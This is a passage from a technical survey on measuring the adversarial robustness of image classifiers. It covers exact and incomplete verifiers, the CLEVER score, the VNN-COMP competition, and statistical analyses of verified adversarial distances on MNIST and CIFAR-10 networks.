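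In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack found, a much larger gap than the average. In these cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled at a more distant example. When Carlini and colleagues first took a small step towards the true nearest example, the attack found it, but random first steps did not help much. If the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it also tended to do badly for the others, so averaging over the targets would not cancel out its errors.

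The fourfold increase in distance after adversarial training was measured only on the 35 pairs for which Reluplex finished on both networks. The paper also calls this an improvement "by an average of 423%", but 423% is the ratio of the two means, so the increase is 323%. For 7 of the 35 pairs, the distance shrank by an average of 12.8%.

Those 35 pairs are not a random sample. On the ordinary network, the 52 pairs that timed out had a mean best-known distance of about 0.078, twice the exact mean for the pairs that finished. Across all 90 pairs, the best-known distances average 0.061 on the ordinary network and 0.203 on the other, a ratio of 3.3. This ratio is also uncertain, because more than half of the ordinary network's distances are only upper bounds. The improvement is real for the pairs that Reluplex solved, but its average size depends on which pairs were solved.

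### Larger networks

MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks from Weng and colleagues. The networks had two or three layers of 20 units, and each image was tested with one random target label. Weng and colleagues reported exact mean distances of 0.078 for the two-layer network and 0.068 for the three-layer one. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave 0.081 for both, which is 4% too large for the first and 19% too large for the second. The two networks therefore look equally robust under the attack alone, although their true means differ by an eighth.

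For bigger networks, Tjeng and colleagues fixed ε and computed the share of test images with an adversarial example within that distance. For one convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, PGD had found errors at ε = 0.1 for 4.11% of images, and the best earlier proofs had shown only that the share was at most 5.82%. MIPVerify determined the result for every image, giving an exact share of 4.38%. This is one exact point on the cumulative curve, with misclassified images counted at distance zero.

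The next table lists some of the other networks, with the mean number of ReLUs per image that the verifier could not prove stable.

| Network | ε | ReLUs | Not proved stable | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 7 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 99 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

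The residual network has the most ReLUs, but fewer than 2% of them needed a binary variable. All four networks used certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss within ε. This training tends to leave most units stable near each image, which makes the network easier to verify.

Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. A network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, trained by a different certified method, took an average of 312 seconds per image to verify. The verifier timed out on 16% of images, so the network's robust error at 0.1 was known only to lie between 14.4% and 30.8%. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. Clean error barely changed, timeouts fell to 3%, and the interval narrowed to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

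Exact distances also show which adversarial examples PGD misses. Tjeng and colleagues grouped images by their exact distance and ran PGD once per image on four networks, each trained for a different ε. PGD nearly always succeeded on images with small distances, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the training ε. This is probably because an image with a distance just below ε has adversarial examples in only a small part of the region that PGD searches. A curve measured with PGD at separate limits may therefore be nearly right at small ε but too low near the training ε, where authors most often report results.

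### Lower bounds from incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier can always determine whether an image has an adversarial example within distance ε. An incomplete verifier analyzes a simplified version of the network that allows every output the real network can produce and some that it can't. If the simplified network never gives a wrong label within ε, the image has no adversarial example within that distance. If it does give a wrong label, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may not produce that label.

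Interval arithmetic is the crudest method. On the one-pixel network, it combines the lowest value of x, 0.4 − ε, with the highest value of h, ε − 0.1 (once ε exceeds 0.1). This gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 7ε on the score, which stays positive until ε reaches about 0.129. This bound on the distance is below the true value of 0.18 because x is lowest at one end of the range and h is highest at the other, so no single image has both values.

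Fast-Lin, a method by Weng and colleagues, keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. It encloses every unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

U·z/(U − L) ≤ h ≤ U·(z − L)/(U − L)

Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the pixels that is a lower bound on the margin between the correct label and a wrong one. If its weights are v, a perturbation of size ε can lower this function by at most ε‖v‖₁, as with a linear classifier. Fast-Lin uses binary search to find the largest ε at which the bound, after this reduction, is still positive, and recomputes L and U for each ε it tries. On the one-pixel network it gives 0.18, the exact distance, because the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and the lowest score is at one of those ends.

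In a network with many units, the simplification can push each unit towards its worst value separately, and the errors build up from layer to layer. On the two-layer and three-layer MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, Fast-Lin's mean lower bounds were 0.031 and 0.023, or 40% and 34% of the exact distances. It was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. With 1,024 units per layer, calculating exact distances with Reluplex was infeasible. Fast-Lin's mean lower bounds were 0.031 for two layers and 0.022 for three, while the attack's mean upper bounds were 0.129 and 0.148, about four and seven times as large. The true means lie between these bounds, but the figures don't show where.

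If ℓ(x) is a lower bound on ρ(x), every image with ρ(x) ≤ ε also has ℓ(x) ≤ ε. The cumulative curve of proved distances therefore lies at or above the true curve, while the curve from an attack lies at or below it:

attacked share ≤ F(ε) ≤ share not proved safe

An incomplete verifier can make a network look less robust than it is, whereas an attack can make it look more robust. Comparing two networks by only the attack curve or only the verification curve can therefore make one look more robust just because it is harder to attack or easier to verify.

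### Proving that one network is more robust

The two curves can show which of two networks is more robust even when neither network's true curve is known. Network A is more robust than network B at ε if the share of A's images not proved safe is smaller than the share of B's images for which an attack succeeded. The first share is an upper bound on the fraction of A's images that have an adversarial example within distance ε, and the second is a lower bound on that fraction for B.

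Here are invented results for five images that both networks classify correctly. Each cell gives the largest distance proved safe, then the distance to the closest adversarial example found, both in units of 1/255.

| Image | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 9 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 7, 8 | 2, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 10 |
| 4 | 9, 12 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 5, 10 | 4, 11 |

At ε = 4, the verifier has proved A safe on every image except the third, so A's curve is at most 0.2. The attack has fooled B on images 1, 2 and 4, so B's curve is at least 0.6. A is therefore more robust than B at this threshold, whatever the true distances are.

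At ε = 8, the attack succeeds on two of A's images and three of B's, which suggests the same ranking. But the verifier has proved only one of A's images safe and none of B's, so A's curve could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and B's anywhere from 0.6 to 1. These ranges overlap, so the ranking is uncertain until a better attack or a stronger proof narrows them.

In the results of Tjeng and colleagues, bounds are enough to rank two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Earlier incomplete proofs had shown that the 4,804-unit network's robust error was at most 5.82%. For the network with 500 hidden units, MIPVerify found adversarial examples or ordinary misclassifications for 14.4% of the images, so its robust error is at least 14.4%. The first network is therefore more robust on this test set, although the second's exact error is known only to within a range of 16 percentage points.

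### CLEVER, an estimated lower bound

For large networks, proofs were too slow or too weak in 2018, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower bound without proving it. If g is the margin between the correct label and a wrong one, moving each pixel by at most ε can lower g by at most ε times the largest value of ‖∇g‖₁ along the way. This gives

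ρ(x) ≥ min( g(x) / max‖∇g‖₁ , R )

for that wrong label, where the maximum covers all images within a chosen radius R. DeepFool's estimate has the same form but uses the gradient at one point, while this bound uses the steepest gradient anywhere nearby.

Finding the true maximum gradient norm is as hard as verification, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling. It computes the gradient at 1,024 random points, keeps the largest norm, and repeats this 500 times. The largest sampled norm is usually below the true maximum, so CLEVER fits the 500 values with a reverse Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for the maxima of bounded quantities, and takes the distribution's upper endpoint as its estimate.

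On the one-pixel network with R = 0.2, the gradient has size 1 below x = 0.5 and size 5 above it. The formula with the true maximum gives 0.3/5 = 0.06, well below the true distance of 0.18. If every sample fell below 0.5, the estimated maximum would be 1 and the score would be too high, at 0.2. This would hardly ever happen here because a quarter of the range lies above 0.5, but in an image with thousands of coordinates the steep region may occupy a tiny share of the volume.

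CLEVER scores were usually plausible. On the small MNIST networks with known exact distances, the mean scores were 0.043 and 0.039, above the proved bounds but below the exact means of 0.078 and 0.068. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, the mean score for random target labels was 0.002, below the mean distance of 0.012 found by the better of two attacks.

But some scores were not lower bounds, because attacks found closer adversarial examples. For a small CIFAR-10 network and the easiest target label, the mean L-infinity score was 0.014, while an attack found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.013. On Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the L2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner attack's distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target, though Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small.

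Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that the score only estimates a bound and fails in the same way as gradient-based attacks. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes any adversarial distance but makes the output flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the score rises to its maximum. CLEVER's theory does not apply to functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The theory then applies, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost surely miss them. Limited numerical precision can have a similar effect without any deliberate defence, and the program gives no warning.

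In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. They tested this workaround on a 121-layer ImageNet network, adding either a reduction to 3 bits per colour channel or JPEG compression. The mean L2 score for the runner-up label was 0.142 without any transformation, 0.102 with the bit reduction and 0.115 with JPEG. Neither transformation raised the score, so the workaround had removed the effect of gradient masking.

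The reply addresses the rounding example but not the wider objection, which concerns masking that nobody has noticed. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows about the masking could remove it. Even with the workaround, a CLEVER score is still an estimate. It can suggest that a stronger attack may exist, but it can't replace the proved bound in a comparison of two networks.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

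Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and the properties to be proved grew in size and complexity in each early edition. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in the 2026 edition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

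Its benchmarks include classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, as well as VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These networks are far larger than those with 20-unit layers for which Reluplex could find exact distances. However, a network's inclusion in the benchmarks does not mean that the tools can verify it. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

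The winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark. It first bounds the network with linear functions, a fast but incomplete method much like Fast-Lin's, and adjusts those functions by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. If the bound is still too weak, the program switches to the exhaustive search of a complete verifier, splitting units into active and inactive cases and computing new bounds for each branch on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer encoding, with its own tight values of L and U.

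Rounding complicates formal proofs. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the two can give different results for an image very close to the border. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove an image safe while another found a counterexample that counted as valid. In 2026, the perturbed image had to stay exactly within the limits. If its output met the conditions only within 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result did not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

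Each question in the competition is a yes/no question at a fixed ε, so a cumulative curve requires several questions per image. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours, enough for, say, 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each. Eight questions, each halving the interval, narrow a starting interval of 0.2 to less than 0.001. For 1,000 images at 3.6 minutes per question, this would take up to 20 days on one machine, and every timeout would leave a wider interval.

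## Statistical studies of verified distances

A verifier can take hours to find the adversarial distance of a single image, so curves of verified distances are usually based on few images. Bosman and colleagues measured about 2,300 distances on 12 MNIST networks and treated each network's distances as a statistical sample. They tested whether the distances follow a standard distribution, whether training and test images give the same curve, and whether the same images have small distances in different networks. Each curve used at most 100 images, so sampling error limits what such tests can detect.

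### Searching 200 thresholds in parallel

All 12 networks are fully connected, and none had adversarial training. Their test accuracy ranges from 75.7% to 99.6%. Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and excluded those that a network misclassified, leaving 76 to 100 images per curve. For each image, they looked for the largest safe threshold among values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

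Ordinary binary search would need at most eight queries for 200 values if the verifier completed every one. In practice, some queries run out of time or memory, and one slow query delays the whole search. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which runs k queries at once at different thresholds. With k = 2, the program might first test 0.133 and 0.267. An adversarial example found within 0.133 also lies within 0.267, and a proof of safety at 0.267 also covers 0.133, so either result lets the program cancel the other query and divide the remaining range again.

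On the training images, running two queries at once (k = 2) instead of one reduced the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, but raised the processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. Running eight took 4,433 seconds and more than twice the processor time of two. Sixteen were slower than eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to the smaller share of memory for each query. Memory share does not fully explain the results, because 39% of queries ran out of memory with k = 1 and only 1% with k = 2, although a single query should have had the most memory. The distances were the same for every k, and the study used k = 2.

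### How much 100 images can show

Suppose that n images are a random sample and that F is the true cumulative curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the measured curve Fₙ is likely to stray from it:

Pr[ largest gap between Fₙ and F > t ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n. A band of this half-width around the measured curve contains the whole true curve with at least 95% probability. The half-width is about 0.14 for 100 images, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. The uncertainty at a single threshold chosen in advance is smaller, about ±0.10 for 100 images when the curve's height is near one half.

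Bosman and colleagues compared curves with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between them. For two separate samples of 100 images each, the gap must reach about 1.36 × √(2/100) = 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. For a gap of 0.10 to be significant, each sample would need about 370 images. The test is less suited to comparing two networks on the same images, because it ignores which distances belong to the same image. An image-by-image comparison can detect smaller differences if the same images tend to be fragile in both networks.

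### Two networks that change places

The study's clearest reversal in robustness ranking is between a network called net and a larger one called relu-4-1024. At ε = 0.012, about three grey levels, net was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly and relu-4-1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04, about ten grey levels, net was robust on 49% and relu-4-1024 on 66%. Net classified 99 of the 100 images correctly, and relu-4-1024 classified 93 correctly. The ranking still reverses if misclassified images count as failures, with net at 99% and relu-4-1024 at about 87% for the smaller threshold, and net at 49% and relu-4-1024 at 61% for the larger one.

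The evidence for the advantage of relu-4-1024 at larger ε is stronger than the evidence for the advantage of net at 0.012. The mean distances on the training images were 0.042 for net and 0.073 for relu-4-1024. If the distances have a standard deviation of 0.04, as in similar networks, the means differ by more than five standard errors, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. The advantage of net at 0.012 comes from six or seven images. On the test images, net was not perfectly robust at this ε, since its smallest verified distance was 0.005.

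Bosman and colleagues plot another crossing, in which relu-4-1024 is more robust than the network net-256x6 below 0.06 and less robust above 0.08. The two networks' mean distances are 0.073 and 0.071. Each curve uses fewer than 100 images, so a different choice of images might well remove or shift the crossing.

### Training images and test images

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant difference between the distances for training and test images in any of the 12 networks, even though training can move the decision boundary away from the training images and so might increase their distances. Bosman and colleagues conclude that the distribution of distances on the training set is enough to analyse a network's robustness.

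That conclusion is too strong for samples of this size, because a true gap of 0.10 would usually have gone undetected. The published means also give some evidence of a small difference. The mean distance was smaller on test images than on training images for ten of the 12 networks, and equal to three decimal places for the other two. Averaged over all 12, it was 0.059 on training images and 0.055 on test images, a difference of about 7%. However, these results are not independent, because all the networks were evaluated on the same two sets of images. The first 100 test images of MNIST may simply be a little harder than the first 100 training images. Testing this explanation would require more images.

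### Are the distances log-normal?

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm has a normal distribution. Log-normal quantities are always positive, and their distribution has a long right tail. If adversarial distances were log-normal, the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms would determine the whole cumulative curve, and an evaluator could estimate it from a few images. J. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that approximate distances for some networks seemed to be normal instead.

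The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected a log-normal distribution for only one of the 12 networks, net-256x4. Bosman and colleagues do not know why the fit is so good, but suggest it might be related to an earlier finding that gradients in ordinary training are close to log-normal.

Failing to reject a distribution does not show that the distances follow it. With 100 images, the standard test rejects a distribution only if its cumulative curve differs from the measured one by at least about 0.136 at some point. For several of these networks, the mean distance is roughly 0.07 and the standard deviation roughly 0.035. The cumulative curves of a normal and a log-normal distribution with these values are never more than about 0.094 apart, so a sample of 100 will often be compatible with both. But the share of very fragile images, those with distances of at most ε = 0.02, is 7.7% under the normal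 distribution and 0.8% under the log-normal, a difference of almost a factor of ten.

The standard test is also too lenient if the analyst fits the distribution to the same data. For 100 images and a fitted normal or log-normal distribution, a gap of about 0.09 is already significant. Bosman and colleagues describe no correction for this.

Larger samples count against the log-normal hypothesis. In an appendix, Bosman and colleagues measured another 400 training images for five of the networks. The new curves did not differ significantly from the old ones, but the log-normal fit now failed the test. They explain this by calling the test overly conservative for large samples, especially with discrete data. But a conservative test rejects too rarely, so this would not explain the failure. More likely, 400 images are enough to reveal a departure from the log-normal distribution that 100 could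 not. The grid of thresholds may contribute, but steps of 0.002 shift curves like these by only two or three percentage points, and a sample of 400 must deviate by about seven to fail the standard test.

Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that the distances are log-normal by using it to estimate their 5% quantile. The program weighted many log-normal curves by how well they fit the measured distances and derived a 95% interval for the quantile. It added images until the interval was narrow enough or no log-normal curve fit, which usually took about 30 images. Kielhöfer repeated this 100 times for each of three networks and compared the results with an interval computed from about 1,000 test images without assuming a particular distribution. The intervals overlapped in 95, 81 and 86 of the 100 runs. Two sound 95% intervals for the same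 quantity should overlap nearly every time, so Kielhöfer concluded that the distances are close to log-normal but that the assumption is too strong.

### The same image in different networks

A cumulative curve does not show which images are fragile, so Bosman and colleagues also ranked the images by distance for each network and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings of pairs of networks. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They included only images that both networks classified correctly.

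On training images, the correlation averaged 0.55 over the 66 pairs of networks and ranged from 0.18 to 0.82. On test images, it averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. The correlation tended to be higher between networks of similar design. It was lowest on both sets between net and relu-4-1024, the two networks whose curves swap order.

The correlation was lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs. Bosman and colleagues mention only one exception, but their published values show five. They suggest that training tends to make networks similarly robust on the same training images and less similar on new ones. This is plausible, but the 66 pairs again share two sets of images, and the correlation for a single pair has a standard error of nearly 0.1.

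If some inputs matter more than others, two networks with nearly identical cumulative curves may therefore not be interchangeable.

### The shift after adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues then adversarially trained new versions of the designs with the lowest and highest median distance, nn and relu-4-1024. One version used the fast gradient sign method with perturbations of up to 0.2, and the other used PGD with perturbations of up to 0.3. The table gives the mean verified distance on training images.

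| Design | Training | Test accuracy | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.030 |
| nn | Fast gradient sign | 91.0% | 0.188 |
| nn | PGD | 80.2% | 0.270 |
| relu-4-1024 | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 |
| relu-4-1024 | Fast gradient sign | 97.8% | 0.244 |
| relu-4-1024 | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 |

The distances grew by a factor of three to nine, far more than sampling error could produce. A verifier measured them, so masked gradients cannot explain the increase either. It is less clear how much of the increase is due to training on adversarial examples, because Bosman and colleagues tuned the training settings of the new networks but took the ordinary ones ready-made from earlier work. The accuracy of nn rose from 75.7% to 91.0%, which suggests that its original training was poor in other ways.

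The curves leave out misclassified images, so they don't show the PGD-trained network's lower accuracy. The ordinary relu-4-1024 network classifies 94.5% of all training images correctly, and the PGD-trained one 78.0%. At ε = 0.012, the ordinary network should still be right on about 0.945 × 0.93 = 88% of images, while the PGD-trained network cannot exceed 78%. If misclassified images are given distance zero, the two curves cross somewhere above 0.012, and the PGD-trained network is better only beyond that point.

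For the convolutional MNIST design convMedG, PGD training with perturbations of up to 0.3 raised the mean distance on test images from 0.127 to 0.288, but training with perturbations of up to 0.1 raised it only to 0.133. These figures are averages of proved lower bounds. The verifier left large gaps for the network trained at 0.1, so its true improvement could be greater.

The test rejected the log-normal fit on test images for seven of the eight MNIST networks trained for robustness. The eighth passed, but 98% of its images had an unresolved gap, so its result describes its lower bounds more than its distances. Both ordinary convolutional MNIST networks also failed, so adversarial training is not the only reason for poor fits. For one design trained on German traffic signs, the ordinary network failed and both adversarially trained versions passed.

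One likely reason for the failures on MNIST is that the distances can extend much farther below the mean than above it, whereas a log-normal distribution has its long tail above the mean. For the PGD-trained relu-4-1024 network, the mean distance is 0.290, the smallest distance on test images is 0.007, and the search stopped at 0.399.

### Verification gaps and missing images

The verification gap is the difference between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest ε at which the verifier found an adversarial example. It cannot be smaller than one step of the grid, which was 0.002 for MNIST and 1/255 (about 0.0039) for the other data sets. The gap grows when the verifier cannot answer queries between the two values. For some images, which Bosman and colleagues call unsolved, the verifier could not answer any query.

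Here are some of their results on test images. The gap is an average over the solved images only.

| Data and network | Training | Unsolved | Failed queries inside the gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu-4-1024 | Ordinary | 0% | 19% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, relu-4-1024 | PGD | 0% | 31% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convMedG | Ordinary | 0% | 78% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convMedG | PGD, up to 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 0.053 |
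| Traffic signs, 7 layers | Ordinary | 0% | 63% | 0.010 |
| Traffic signs, 7 layers | PGD | 0% | 85% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, conv-big | Ordinary | 22% | 39% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, conv-big | Fast gradient sign | 54% | 44% | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, conv-big | PGD | 47% | 51% | 0.046 |

For the fully connected MNIST networks, the gaps are barely wider than the grid, so the curves are nearly exact for the images in the sample. The CIFAR-10 curves are much less informative. The unsolved share ranged from 19% to 62% across the eight CIFAR-10 networks and exceeded half for four of them. For the PGD-trained conv-big network, unsolved images and images with failed queries inside the gap make up 98% of the sample. The network's average gap of 0.046 is wider than the range from 0 to the usual threshold of 8/255. Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of most of their analysis for these reasons.

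Adding images would narrow the sampling band but not the verification gap. Leaving out unsolved images can also bias the curve. If unsolved images have larger distances than solved ones, as the timed-out cases in the Reluplex experiment seemed to, a curve from only the solved images would make the network look less robust than it is. Bosman and colleagues chose not to replace unsolved images because that would favour images that are easy to verify, but dropping them has a similar effect. It is safer to count every correctly classified image and, where the verifier gave no answer, to give the distance a lower bound of zero and no upper bound.

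Adversarial training also made verification slower. For nn, the number of queries that timed out rose from 3 to 209 after training with the fast gradient sign method and to 178 after PGD training. Distances are therefore often hardest to measure for adversarially trained networks, where they matter most for judging the defence.

### The robustness margin

Each distance takes a lot of computation, so it helps to know how many are enough to compare two networks. In *Robustness Margin* (2025), Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues proposed comparing networks by a low quantile with a confidence interval. The robustness margin at σ is the σ-quantile of the distances of correctly classified inputs, so with σ = 0.05, 95% of these inputs have at least this distance. They argue that a user can choose an acceptable share of failures more easily than a threshold in grey levels. The choice of σ still affects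 the comparison, because if two networks' curves cross, their ranking can change with σ.

The first of their two intervals requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. Its ends are two of the n measured distances. The number of sampled images whose distance falls below the true margin has a binomial distribution with n trials and probability σ. Let b(q) be the q-quantile of that distribution. The ends of a 95% interval are the distances ranked b(0.025) + 1 and b(0.975) + 1, counting from the smallest. With σ = 0.05, these are the 2nd and 11th smallest distances for 100 images, and the 38th and 65th for 1,000 images.

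The second interval is parametric, because it assumes that the distances are log-normal. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the distances. The estimated margin is exp(m − 1.645s), since 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The interval accounts for the uncertainty in both m and s:

from exp(m − t₀.₉₇₅ · s/√n) to exp(m − t₀.₀₂₅ · s/√n)

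The two t values are quantiles of the noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n. The printed definitions of the mean and deviation use the distances themselves, but the method works only with their logarithms, as the accompanying text explains.

Suppose 100 distances have a median of 0.06 and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6. The estimated margin is about 0.022, and the parametric interval, which assumes the distances are log-normal, runs from about 0.018 to 0.026. If that assumption is true, an interval computed without it would typically run from about 0.017 to 0.029. The parametric interval is narrower because it depends on all 100 distances, while the other depends mainly on the few smallest.

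Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three ordinary MNIST networks for which they had distances for about 1,000 images. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 10 to 850 and counted how often the intervals of two networks did not overlap. The parametric method reliably identified the network with the larger margin from about 100 images, and the other method needed at least 200. With too few images, both methods usually gave overlapping intervals and rarely identified the wrong network.

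The exception was the method without a distributional assumption, which often ranked one network above another with the same margin when it used fewer than 20 images. This happens because all the distances in a small sample can lie above the true margin. With 20 images, the chance of this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, by the binomial formula. The smallest distance is then too large to serve as the lower end of the interval, so the interval misses the margin. The chance falls below 2.5% only with 72 or more images.

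The figures of 100 and 200 images apply to fairly large differences. In the earlier thesis, Kielhöfer gave intervals for the same three networks from about 1,000 test images: 0.009 to 0.017 for net, 0.007 to 0.015 for relu-4-1024 and 0.017 to 0.025 for net-256x4. The midpoint of the last interval is more than 60% above each of the other two midpoints. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the difference between two margins roughly quadruples the number of images needed to detect it.

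The thesis ranks net-256x4 above the other two networks, but the later work ranks it below them. The labels may be swapped in one of the two works, which would not affect the required sample sizes.

Kielhöfer's intervals also help check the reversal between net and relu-4-1024, because their endpoints come from measured distances. They imply that at least 3.7% of the test images that net classifies correctly have an adversarial example within 0.011, and that at most 6.5% of those that relu-4-1024 classifies correctly have one within 0.013. At ε = 0.012, the networks therefore differ by at most about three percentage points on these images, compared with seven in the sample of training images.

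Kielhöfer and colleagues consider the parametric interval accurate because its range over the 1,000 samples always overlapped the reference. That range runs from nearly the lowest lower bound to nearly the highest upper bound of the individual intervals, so it can overlap the reference even if many of them do not. This check is weaker than the one in the thesis, which counted overlaps interval by interval.

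The parametric interval is even more doubtful after adversarial training. For example, if 90% of a network's images have distance 0.30 and 10% have distance 0.03, the true 5% margin is 0.03. The logarithms of the distances have a mean of −1.43 and a standard deviation of 0.69, so the log-normal formula gives a margin of about 0.077, more than twice the true value. A larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The other method remains valid for such a network if the distances are accurate, but it needs more images.

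### Easy and hard images

A random sample can still contain more easy or hard images than usual, and a sample that isn't random can differ even more. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) ranked 100 images by the network's loss and compared the 50 easiest with the 50 hardest. The mean distance of the easy half was about 2.2 times that of the hard half for LeNet on MNIST and 2.6 times for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. They measured L2 distance, and their distances are probably far too large because they searched only random directions, but the difference between the halves shows how much the choice of images can matter.

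Their remedy is to divide each distance by a function of the loss, −ln(e^loss − 1), before averaging. For a linear classifier with two labels, this function equals the score w·x + b of a correctly classified image. Since the L2 distance is the score divided by ‖w‖₂, the ratio is 1/‖w‖₂ for every such image, and the average does not depend on which of these images are sampled. For the two deep networks, the ratio still varied between the halves, but much less than the mean distance did.

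The remedy makes the measure depend on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 does not change any adversarial distance, but it makes the linear classifier's ratio 100 times smaller, so the ratio can rank two equally robust networks differently. When Giraudon and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 60 images, the mean distance tripled, from 2.4 to 7.1, while the ratio rose sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.49. Part of the ratio's larger increase may reflect a difference in scale between the two networks' scores.

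### Differences between classes

A common way to check a classifier for bias is to compare its accuracy across classes. In 2024, Bosman, Münz and colleagues extended this check to adversarial distances in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, using 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. A pooled sample of 100 images has only about ten per digit, which gives a 95% band of ±0.43 around each digit's distribution curve. With 100 images per digit, the band is ±0.14, so even this design can detect only large differences between classes.

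A pooled curve is the weighted average of the class curves:

F(ε) = π₁F₁(ε) + … + π_C F_C(ε)

Here π_c is the share of images that belong to class c, and C is the number of classes. If ten classes are equally common and an adversary can change the predicted class of 2% of the images in each of nine classes and 60% of those in the tenth, the pooled curve has a height of 7.8%. A second network with a height of 7.8% in every class would have the same pooled height. If the networks classified traffic signs and the fragile class were stop signs, they would carry very different risks.

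Pooling can even reverse a comparison when the evaluator leaves out misclassified images, because the weights then depend on the network. Suppose that a test set has 100 easy and 100 hard images. At some ε, an adversary can flip the following numbers of correctly classified images:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class | 10 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Hard class | 60 of 100 | 13 of 20 |
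| Pooled | 70 of 200 (35%) | 28 of 120 (23%) |

Network A has the lower share in both classes, 10% against 15% and 60% against 65%, but the higher share overall. Network B looks better because it misclassifies most of the hard class, so few images from that class remain in its sample. Its robust accuracy is 46%, compared with 65% for A. If misclassified images stay in the sample with distance zero, both networks have the same class weights, and a network that is better in every class is also better overall.

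In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi (2024) found that a class's number of false positives had a significant effect on how vulnerable it was to attack. False positives are images of other classes that the network assigns to that class. An evaluator who draws a separate curve for each class can also record the wrong label that the network gives each closest adversarial example, to see whether most of the errors fall into a few classes.

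## Curves measured by attack across training methods and benchmarks

Comparisons of larger networks rely on attacks, so the curves in this section lie at or below the true ones. In these comparisons, robust training greatly lowers the curve, but the curves of two robustly trained networks often cross.

### Five small networks on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The first three used ordinary, adversarial, and provable (certified) training. The other two used a margin penalty, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. One combined the penalty with adversarial training, and the other applied it to L1 and L-infinity distance at once.

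The table gives the robust error at three thresholds, measured with PGD on the full test set.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Provable | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin penalty and adversarial | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin penalty for two norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

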